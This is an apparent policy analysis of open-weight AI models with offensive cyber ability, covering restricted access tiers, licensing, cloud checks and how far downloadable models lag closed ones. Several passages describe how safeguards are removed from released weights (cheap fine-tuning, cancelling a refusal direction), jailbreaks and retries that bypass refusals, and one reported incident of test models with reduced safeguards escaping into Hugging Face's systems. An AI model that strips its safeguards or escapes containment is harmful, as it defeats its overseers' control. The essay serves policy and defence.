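A developer that publishes weights loses custody of them as completely as if they had been stolen. Knowingly possessing stolen weights is generally a crime, but someone who downloads released weights has them lawfully, so police have nothing to investigate until that person breaks some other law.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what the developer of a hosted model can do and a publisher of weights can't: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, spot unusual activity, cut people off, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and retire the model. When someone finds a jailbreak for a hosted model, for example, the developer can fix it for every user at once. A publisher can only offer a better version and hope people switch, which an attacker has no reason to do.

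Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) concede in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that identity checks, filters and oversight of deployment all depend on controlling the interface between the user and the model. Z.ai (Zhipu), which co-wrote the framework, develops the GLM models and publishes its own weights.

### Why refusals are easy to remove

A model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned. The developer creates this tendency by training the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, which makes openings like "I can't help with that" more likely. Someone who has the weights can train the model again on harmful requests paired with helpful answers, which makes those answers more likely instead. This takes little training because the refusal training did not remove the knowledge needed to answer.

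Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing power. Tse and colleagues say an attacker doesn't have to write the training examples, because the model can generate them.

*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by Thinking Machines, an American developer that has released two models, cites research on why refusals are fragile. One group found that refusal training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, so a model that starts to help tends to continue. Another found that refusal depends on a single direction in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Anyone with the weights can cancel that direction without further training.

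Some hosted models have a similar weakness, because their developers let customers train their own versions. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an experiment that used OpenAI's own service to weaken the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. But OpenAI can delete the altered model and close the customer's account.

Once weights are released, one skilled person can remove the safeguards for everyone else. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that thousands of versions with safeguards deliberately removed are available on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

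### What testers found

Attackers may not need to remove an open-weight model's safeguards. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking abilities of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the safeguards barely hindered the tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that V4-Pro occasionally refused, mainly when asked to work out how a program functions without its source code. The testers got past these refusals by retrying a few times.

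AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack a simulated company network.

In a separate assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI (2026) found that the model would help develop exploits, though it seemed to resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI added that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, no matter how robust the safeguards are.

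GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks that the safety organisation SaferAI gave it in offensive hacking and in biology with possible weapons uses. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it.

These results partly reflect the developers' choices. Z.ai could have trained GLM-5.2 to refuse more requests, which would have discouraged casual misuse but not someone willing to download an altered version. The Next Web also reports that the research organisation FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, in two hosted models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. But because Google and xAI host these models, they can fix the weaknesses for every user.

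Thinking Machines sensibly tested its Inkling models without refusals before release. It trained versions to comply with harmful requests and found that they gave no more dangerous help than open-weight models already available. But Tse and colleagues warn that if every developer compares its model with the last one released, small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

### Giving weights only to approved people

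In 2023, Meta tried to limit its LLaMA models to researchers it approved, but someone leaked the weights through a link on the message board 4chan. A week later, a programmer released software that could run the smallest version on a laptop. Meta kept approving researchers after the leak, but that July it offered the next version, Llama 2, to almost anyone who accepted its terms.

Better vetting would help, but a little arithmetic shows its limits. If each of n holders has a probability p of leaking the weights in a given year, and they act independently, then:

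chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the holders are very trustworthy, and p, the chance that any one of them leaks the weights in a given year, is one in a thousand. The chance of at least one leak a year is then about 2% with 20 holders and 63% with 1,000. A drug regulator could be satisfied with licensees that honest, but a single leak of weights is enough to defeat the licensing.

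Developers can hide identifying marks in weights, and a different mark in each copy could help show who leaked it. This might deter some licensees, but it would not bring leaked files back. Tse and colleagues also note that people can defeat such marks with some effort.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European research organisation, suggests that the weights of some future models might be released only to verified users for approved purposes. Toh and Jain would allow controlled downloads of moderately capable models but not of the most capable, which people could use only through hosted or similarly structured access. The arithmetic supports their rule against downloads for any model that would do serious harm if it leaked.

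In August 2026 Z.ai tried a temporary version of user licensing. It announced GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking skills, but withheld the weights for two weeks while selected security partners used the model in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai acknowledged it would lose control once the weights were public.

The delay gave defenders a short head start. Z.ai said its models had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Volunteers maintain many such projects, and two weeks gives them little time to check and repair that many flaws.

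Thinking Machines suggests another intermediate step, which it already sells as a service called Tinker. Customers train their own version of a model while the weights stay on the company's servers. They get much of the freedom to adapt the model, and the company can still monitor them and withdraw access. This is better suited to a firm that wants a specialised model than to one that needs to work offline.

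### Terms that forbid misuse

Most released models come with a copyright licence, but few forbid particular uses. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face and found an explicit licence for 85% of them, but an acceptable-use policy for only 21%. About 61% had permissive open-source licences, such as MIT or Apache 2.0. These give everyone broad rights to use and change the model, so they leave little room for a ban on hacking.

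Even a clear ban may not hold up in court. Chae and colleagues explain that American judges are often sceptical of terms that a user could reach only through a link and may never have seen. Copyright requires a human author, so it may not protect weights.

The larger obstacle is that the developer usually can't detect a breach. Özcan and colleagues cite Meta's open-weight models, which people allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence explicitly prohibited it.

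Licence terms work better against companies that sell access to a model. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3's licence requires some of these companies to make a separate agreement with Moonshot, but exempts people who keep the model and its answers to themselves. Moonshot can enforce this against a hosting company, which has customers and an address. It could also use the agreements to require hosts to check their users, but a criminal who runs K3 privately would not have to sign one.

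### Leaving the dangerous skill out

An attacker needs more work to teach a model something it never learned than to restore a skill its developer has suppressed. Developers can therefore remove dangerous material from the text used in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Tse and colleagues consider this one of the strongest defences for released weights. Attempts to make a finished model forget what it knows have worked much less well. Researchers have reversed some of the best methods by training the model on as few as ten unrelated examples.

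In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make filtering harder to undo, using medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They ranked the training documents by medical content and removed the top fifth of the text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step in the opposite direction, which made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents.

To simulate an attacker, they then trained each finished model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on the unfiltered text. The table shows how much training this took for their largest models, which had about a billion parameters.

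| Defence | Tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Filtering out documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering, then making the finished model forget | 0.15 million |
| Filtering out individual medical words | 0.23 million |
| Filtering with suppression during training (DETER) | 2.09 million |

DETER made the attack about 20 times longer than document filtering did, and the advantage grew with model size. But the attacker still needed only 2.09 million tokens, which is about 16 novels' worth of text and 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion tokens used in the model's original training. The attack didn't recover everything, since the model still did worse on medical questions than one with filtering alone. The result is promising for research but far from enough to justify releasing a dangerous model. Kimi K3 is also about 2,700 times larger than any model Glarou and Jaggi tested.

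Hacking skill is probably harder to keep out of a model than dangerous biology. Thinking Machines suggests that much dangerous biology depends on specific facts, such as laboratory protocols, which a model learns from particular documents. Finding a flaw in a program depends more on understanding code, which is one of the main things customers want from a model. Researchers have tested filtering mostly on biology, chemistry and medicine, so there is much less evidence about its effect on hacking.

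GLM-5.3 gives another reason for doubt. Z.ai's download page, *GLM-5.3*, states that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from post-training. It scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on exploitation tests, and Axios reports that Z.ai had let it practise cyber tasks. If practice can add that much skill, someone with the weights and enough chips could give a filtered model similar practice. An attacker can also put missing information, such as a hacking manual, in the prompt.

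Modular training, a newer approach, would fit licensing better. It puts chosen abilities in separate modules, which the developer can withhold at release. A developer could then publish the general model and serve a hacking module only to vetted customers. Anthropic, which has worked on modular training with AE Studio, thinks it may be promising. Tse and colleagues say, however, that researchers have so far demonstrated withholding modules only at small scale.

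### Could cloud companies check the users?

Someone who downloads Kimi K3 still needs hardware to run it. Moonshot advises using 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that do a model's calculations. At eight chips to a server, that is at least eight servers, which would cost several million dollars. Most users would have to rent them, so cloud companies could ask for a licence first and keep records of who rented what. Their position would be much like that of companies that screen DNA orders.

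Such checks have some precedent. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers.

But a single attacker needs fewer than 64 chips. K3's weights fit in the memory of one eight-chip server, which would run the model more slowly and for fewer users. If each chip rents for $5 an hour, the server costs $40 an hour, or about $1,900 for a weekend. A rule that covered only 64-chip rentals would miss this attacker, and extending it to eight-chip rentals would also cover many ordinary businesses.

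What a company can check also depends on what it sells.

| How someone runs a released model | Who could ask for a licence | What that company could see |
|---|---|---|
| Through a company that serves the model | The hosting company | Requests and answers |
| On rented chips | The cloud company | Who pays and for how many chips |
| On specialised chips they own | The seller of the chips | Nothing after the sale |
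| On an ordinary computer | Nobody, in practice | Nothing |

A company that serves K3 through an API can vet its users, filter their requests and close their accounts, which gives it nearly the same control over them as Anthropic has over Claude's users. A company that only rents out chips would have to inspect its customers' private work to learn which model they were running. Confidential computing can hide a developer's weights from cloud staff, but it can also hide an attacker's work from them.

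Many of the companies that would do the checking signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a joint letter dated 24 July. Its more than 200 signatories include Amazon, Microsoft, the cloud company CoreWeave and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, but Anthropic did not sign, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

The signatories accept that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and do not propose checking users. They might still agree to check them, but cloud and chip companies earn more when more people run open models, so it would probably take a law to make these companies turn customers away.

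Even then, attackers could choose a smaller model. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Compressed to four bits each, they would take up 160 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a single top-end AI chip. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* ranks GLM-5.3, rather than the much larger K3, as the best open-weight model for hacking as of October. Epoch AI also found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match the best models within a year. Gomes points out that free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio already let people run compressed models at home, without a cloud company.

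Attackers who do need a large model could rent from a foreign host. Gomes cites a count of 30 countries with public cloud data centres that offer AI chips. An American rule would not bind a foreign company with no business in the United States. Governments, universities and large companies also have private clusters, and some buyers get chips illegally. By December 2025 the US Justice Department had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months.

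Licensing through cloud companies would still stop some people. Tse and colleagues think hardware costs confine the danger from the largest models mostly to well-resourced attackers, and checks on rentals would help keep it confined. This protection would last until a smaller model became as capable, which Epoch AI estimates takes at most a year.

### What a licence would take away

Released weights have benefits that hosted access can't fully match. A hospital can run a model on its own server, so patient records never leave the building. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings, which is how they found that refusals were so shallow.

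Users of released weights also depend less on a supplier. When Anthropic withdrew its two newest models in June 2026 in response to the US export order, businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. A model running on their own machines would have kept working. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open weights as one form of insurance for countries without a leading AI developer.

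Defenders' case for using released weights is strongest in an emergency. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing with reduced safeguards had got out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face investigated the breach, the guardrails on leading American models blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2. Vetted access to a hosted model might have solved the problem, but Anthropic aims to decide on applications for even its lowest tier of access within two days, which is a long time during an attack.

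Anthropic opposes a ban on open weights and calls models without dangerous abilities a public good, but it doubts that giving everyone powerful models helps defenders more than attackers. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos similarly argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells hosted models. The argument is still a good one in the case of hacking, because a defender who finds a flaw has to repair it on every affected machine. Anthropic would prefer to require safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release, while the developer can still hold back the weights.

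Gomes objects that restricting access can make AI harder to govern, because it pushes people towards foreign hosts, smuggled chips and unapproved tools. Gomes cites a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using banned AI tools. This shows that people evade inconvenient rules, but it is weak evidence about attackers, many of whom would have avoided a monitored service anyway.

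The objection is more convincing for ordinary users. If a bank moves from an American host that keeps logs to a foreign one that doesn't, the authorities can no longer monitor a harmless customer and gain nothing in return. Gomes expects fewer such moves where people have a good lawful alternative, such as subsidised access to monitored cloud services. A licence for using large open models on rented chips would therefore need to be quick and cheap to get, and to cover only models with serious hacking ability. Otherwise it would mainly drive away people who would have qualified.

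## What do these limits mean for restricted cyber models?

A restricted tier keeps a hacking ability from attackers only until someone publishes a model with the same ability. The catch-up lag is how long it takes, after a closed model appears, for a downloadable model to match it on given tests. In 2026, testers mostly put the lag for hacking at four to seven months. Defenders have that long to get access to the closed model, find and fix the flaws in their software, and get the fixes onto users' machines.

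### How far behind are downloadable models?

AISI, the British government's testing institute, compared open and closed models in July 2026 using two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a flaw in a website or working out what a program does without seeing its source code, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

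The other kind of test was a cyber range, a simulated network for a model to attack. AISI's main range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has few ranges. AISI also can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't carry out such a long plan.

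The gap had narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI measured for open models released between January and September 2025. But in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps.

Later in July, UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 against the newest American models. They used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build exploits for 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. A model gets partial credit for milestones such as crashing the program or reading its memory. Kimi K3 never reached the last milestone, running any code the attacker chooses, while the leading models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. K3 scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models,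 according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

On the cyber range "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the best closed models had done so six or seven times. The range has no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a complete run shows that a model can take over a small, weakly defended network. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers would have noticed a smaller gap, because the safeguards would block their advanced requests.

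In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) estimated the lag for GLM-5.3 using an Epoch AI index that combines several hacking benchmarks into one score. The table shows this estimate beside the others.

| Tester and test | Downloadable model | Closed models it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
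| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, cyber range | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, hacking overall | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking index | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models of the time | 6 to 7 months |

### Why the estimates differ

A lag measured in months depends on how steadily the closed models improve. Suppose the best closed model scores 40 in February and its successor scores 70 in April. A downloadable model that scores 42 in June has caught up with February's model, so it is four months behind. A downloadable model that scores 65 in August is far better, but it still beats only February's model, so it is six months behind. This may be why Epoch AI's estimate in October was no shorter than AISI's in July, even though GLM-5.3 is much better at hacking than GLM-5.2.

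The lag depends even more on which skill is tested. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, Z.ai reported a score of 84.5% for GLM-5.3. According to Axios, this beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so there was no lag on that test. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 trailed both. The lag that matters to a defender therefore depends on whether they worry about attackers finding flaws or exploiting them.

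Some tests are too easy to separate the best models. Epoch AI explains that scores were close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5. Newer tests such as ExploitBench showed that Mythos Preview was much better at building exploits, a difference the earlier benchmarks did not show.

Results from a small number of attempts can also mislead. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported in May that GPT-5.5 had completed "The Last Ones" in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three, and concluded that defenders' head start was disappearing. A difference of one success in ten attempts could easily be luck. According to Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026), AISI reported later that month that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded six times. It also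 completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before.

How far open models lag in general ability is a poor guide to how far they lag in hacking. Epoch AI found in May that the best open models were about four months behind on its general index, a shorter lag than it later found for hacking. CAISI found a shorter lag in hacking for GLM-5.2, which hacked about as well as a model from February 2026 but was only as capable overall as one from December 2025. The two organisations used different benchmarks and looked at different models. A developer can also concentrate on hacking, as Z.ai did when it trained GLM-5.3 on practice attacks.

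### Has a downloadable model caught up with Mythos Preview?

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that models with abilities similar to those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Like Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 can build a complete exploit without human help. In the researchers' simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

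Anthropic has an interest in showing that released weights are dangerous, but other testers also found a large improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though still behind the leading models.

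These results don't quite show a match. If GLM-5.3 doubled GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score of 24%, it would reach about 48%, well below the 76% that the top American models averaged in July. Lee and Barry's estimate also suggests a gap, since six to seven months before GLM-5.3's August release was January or February, and Mythos Preview didn't appear until April.

GLM-5.3 can most likely do what made Mythos Preview worth restricting, but less reliably. Because an attacker can run a model many times and needs only one working exploit, defenders should assume that attackers have had this ability since Z.ai published the weights in late August, about 20 weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The restricted tiers have since moved to stronger models, such as Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Cyber, and the evidence on GLM-5.3 doesn't suggest that any downloadable model matches those.

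The lag also depends on what developers choose to publish. In October Moonshot announced that it had removed hacking material from the training of its newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, while keeping general coding skills. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) quotes the company's aim of not releasing weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The same month, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. If it adopted these controls and applied them to published weights, the lag could become much longer, because the best downloadable models are Chinese.

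However, leaving hacking out of a model's training may not work well. Epoch AI's researchers noted that early benchmark results suggested K3.1 Pro might be better than GLM-5.3 at turning security fixes into exploits. A model that is better at programming in general may hack well even without being trained to hack.

### How much time does a restricted tier buy?

The head start that defenders get is shorter than the catch-up lag, because they spend part of it waiting for approval and part of it working:

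time left = catch-up lag − time to get access − time to find and patch flaws

Suppose a software company gets approval in two weeks and needs ten more to find and patch the flaws in its product. If the catch-up lag is 26 weeks, or about six months, the company finishes with 14 weeks to spare. If the lag is 17 weeks, or about four months, it finishes with five. Shortening the lag by about a third cuts the spare time by nearly two thirds.

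Approval often takes longer than two weeks. The second group of Glasswing partners got access in June, roughly eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The table shows the effect of such a delay, still assuming ten weeks for the work.

| Catch-up lag | Time left with access after 2 weeks | Time left with access after 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 17 weeks | 5 weeks | None, and 1 week late |
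| 20 weeks (Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3) | 8 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 26 weeks | 14 weeks | 8 weeks |
| 30 weeks | 18 weeks | 12 weeks |

Ten weeks is only an assumption, and some teams work much faster. Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April 2026, after it got access to Mythos Preview. It had fixed about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both the model and better techniques for directing models and filtering out their false alarms. A volunteer who maintains a small project would probably need more than ten weeks to build something similar and work through the results.

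The time left before the downloadable model comes out also has to cover installation, since a patch protects only the machines it is installed on. A hospital that takes six weeks to install updates would finish eight weeks early if it had 14 weeks left. If it had only five, it would still be running the vulnerable version when the model came out.

### A published fix can become an exploit in two days

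Installing updates slowly is more dangerous than it used to be, because attackers can learn from a fix where the flaw was. Firefox is open source, so anyone can read a security fix when Mozilla adds it to the public code, before the update reaches users. Security researchers call this delay the patch gap.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could use this gap. They gave it only information that was public when each version of Firefox came out, and up to 48 hours to build an attack. The model had to make a web page that read a file from a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker without the visitor clicking on anything. It succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

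If a fix is public for seven days before the update arrives, an attacker who needs 12 to 48 hours has at least five days when every user is exposed. People who put off updating are exposed longer. Mozilla usually keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, partly to protect these people, but GLM-5.3 could work from the fix itself.

The $1,000 price understates how hard the attacks were. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox project, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline copy of the environment. On the most recent versions, the attacks also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which patched it on 27 October, and this should make similar attacks harder. The team spent about another $100,000 on attacking Chrome and failed, though they don't regard this as strong evidence that a better model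 or better prompts would also fail.

Claude Mythos Preview had shown the same skill earlier. Anthropic reports that the model built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox patches and another eight from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. GLM-5.3's score of six out of six does not mean it is better than Mythos Preview. A Firefox release usually fixes several flaws, so GLM-5.3 could succeed by exploiting any one of them. Anthropic also set Mythos Preview the harder goal of running code on the target.

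This creates a problem for the restricted tiers because early access helps defenders publish far more fixes, and each fix gives attackers a clue to the flaw it repairs. In April, when Mozilla published 14 months' worth of fixes in one month, an attacker needed scarce expertise or a restricted model to exploit the flaws quickly. Since late August, an attacker has been able to use a model that anyone can download. A company that publishes its fixes near the end of the catch-up lag, or installs them slowly, may therefore expose flaws to attackers just as they get a model that can exploit them.

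Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and move them from test versions to the main release faster. They also advise against fixing several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them. Firefox and Chrome already release updates every week, which may not be fast enough against an attack that takes two days to build. A restricted programme could make these practices a condition of access for companies that maintain widely used software.

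### What should a licence cover?

*Asymmetry by Design*, the 2025 report on differential access, proposes restricting each ability according to how much it would help attackers. Developers would promote wide access to low-risk abilities, vet the users of riskier ones, and limit the most dangerous ones to selected defenders, who would get access first so that they could prepare before attackers gained the same abilities.

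Wybitul, by contrast, would tie access to the user's verified credentials, and Toh and Jain would tie it to how capable the model is.

These ideas are compatible if a licence names both an ability and a user. For example, it could let six named testers at one firm build exploits for systems they have permission to test. A licence for "cyber work" in general would be too broad, because a volunteer would need one to check their own code. A licence for a particular model would soon be out of date, because an ordinary model may have the same ability six months later.

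The test results suggest requiring a licence to use a model for building exploits, but not for finding bugs. GLM-5.3 finds known flaws about as well as the leading closed models, so making ordinary developers apply for a licence to look for bugs in their own software would do little to slow attackers. However, Kimi K3 failed completely at building reliable exploits for well-defended software in July, and GLM-5.3 could not break into Chrome in October. Defenders need exploits too, which is a reason to license this ability rather than remove it from every model.

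### When should a tier be loosened?

Once attackers can download a model with a given ability, restricting that ability on a hosted model mainly holds back defenders. A developer could loosen a tier's restrictions when independent testers find that a downloadable model does the same work about as reliably and cheaply. By this rule, it should now be fairly easy for defenders to get help turning Firefox fixes into exploits, but help with attacking Chrome should stay restricted.

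The rule should consider reliability because one success can be misleading. Kimi K3's single completion of "The Last Ones" in ten attempts is a warning, but the best closed model completed it seven times. Cost already favours the downloadable models. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $15.17 a task for Opus 4.6 and estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2. An attacker who can do the job with either therefore has little reason to pay for the hosted model, whose provider also keeps records.

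A hosted model might still be more convenient, and loosening its tier could help attackers who can't set up a model of their own. But attackers don't have to set one up. Ament and colleagues used GLM-5.3 through several hosting companies, including Z.ai, and none of them refused a request or blocked the work. The researchers had described the task as a security exercise, but an attacker could do the same.

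Loosening a tier should mean admitting more people while continuing to monitor them. The developer would keep its logs, its bans on plainly criminal work and its power to reverse the decision. Z.ai could not keep these controls over GLM-5.3 once it had published the weights. OpenAI already loosens restrictions to some extent as models age, since users in its lower tier get fewer refusals on older models but not on the newest one.

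Loosening every tier after a fixed period would be simpler than running regular tests, but a six-month wait, for example, would have kept Mythos Preview's main ability restricted for more than a month after GLM-5.3 came out. The same wait could loosen a tier too early if Chinese developers began to hold back their weights. AISI, CAISI and Epoch AI already do much of the work that regular tests require. Their results would also be more credible than a developer's own judgement, because a developer that sells access earns more when it admits more customers.

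### What should follow a theft?

If someone steals the weights of a restricted model, the thief's catch-up lag falls to zero. A company that expected 26 weeks might get only the few before the theft. If the thief copied the weights in week eight, a company that needed two weeks for approval and ten for the work would still be four weeks from finishing.

Developers should have to report a theft of model weights quickly, just as laboratories must report a missing pathogen immediately. The government and the maintainers of critical software need to know first, because they can change which flaws they fix and how fast. The developer should also speed up approvals and pass on every serious unfixed flaw its model has found. If an immediate public announcement would help the thief, it could wait a few days, but not months, because hospitals and power companies also have to decide how urgently to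 install updates.

After a theft, the developer should keep vetting users but admit defenders much faster, rather than open the tier to everyone. A government that steals a model will probably want to keep it to itself, and other attackers will still be unable to get it. If the thief posts the weights online, restricting the same abilities on the hosted model no longer keeps them from anyone, and the developer should loosen the tier as it would after an ordinary release.

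If a customer's login is stolen, the provider only needs to close the account and warn those affected. Other defenders don't need to change their plans unless the thief had access long enough to collect many exploits.

### Who gets in?

Security firms now compete partly on their access to models, so Anthropic and OpenAI influence which of them prosper. Approved firms' advantage can outlast the catch-up lag, because a new restricted model can arrive before downloadable models match the previous one. Anthropic had Mythos 5 by June, well before a downloadable model could do what Mythos Preview did in April. A firm that is always outside the restricted tier would therefore stay several months behind its approved competitors, even if it eventually got every ability they had.

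Published criteria, appeals to an outside body and no cap on how many firms may join would make it harder for a developer to refuse a firm for competing with a favoured partner. The developer would still have some influence, because it would decide what its models can do and what they cost.

Small defenders have a more serious complaint about being excluded. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to restricted models such as Mythos and argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too. Moonshot similarly argues that open models let more organisations check old systems that get little attention. Both companies benefit from the argument, but Anthropic itself expected far more organisations to need such tools than it had given access to.

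A small team that waits for a downloadable model gets it on the same day as attackers, so it has no head start. It would be better off with early access to a hosted model, even a limited version. If nobody on a project has time to apply, an approved organisation could scan its code and send the maintainers tested fixes along with a list of bugs, without giving anyone else a login. Volunteers would still have to review the fixes, so the large companies that depend on these projects should help pay for that work.

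Foreign defenders also risk losing access for political reasons, as they did for several weeks in June 2026. Excluding them weakens security at home too, because the same software runs in many countries. If a maintainer in Paris can't find a flaw in a program that American hospitals use, those hospitals stay vulnerable. A government could still reasonably exclude organisations that work for a hostile military.

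The broadest objection is that attackers will use released models anyway. Uren (2026) argued in June that progress in open-weight models had made the debate over restricting Mythos moot. Uren was writing about a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and took the agencies to believe that it was no longer possible to keep AI's hacking powers from attackers.

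That was too early for exploit building, the ability that mattered most. The best downloadable model in June, GLM-5.2, hacked about as well as a closed model from February. In July, Kimi K3 still completed no exploits on a test where the leading models completed about half. The restriction on Mythos Preview therefore kept this ability from attackers for roughly two months after Uren wrote. Now that GLM-5.3 is available, the objection is mostly right about the abilities of April 2026, and continuing to restrict them would do little good. The objection does not yet apply to exploits that only the newest restricted models can build.
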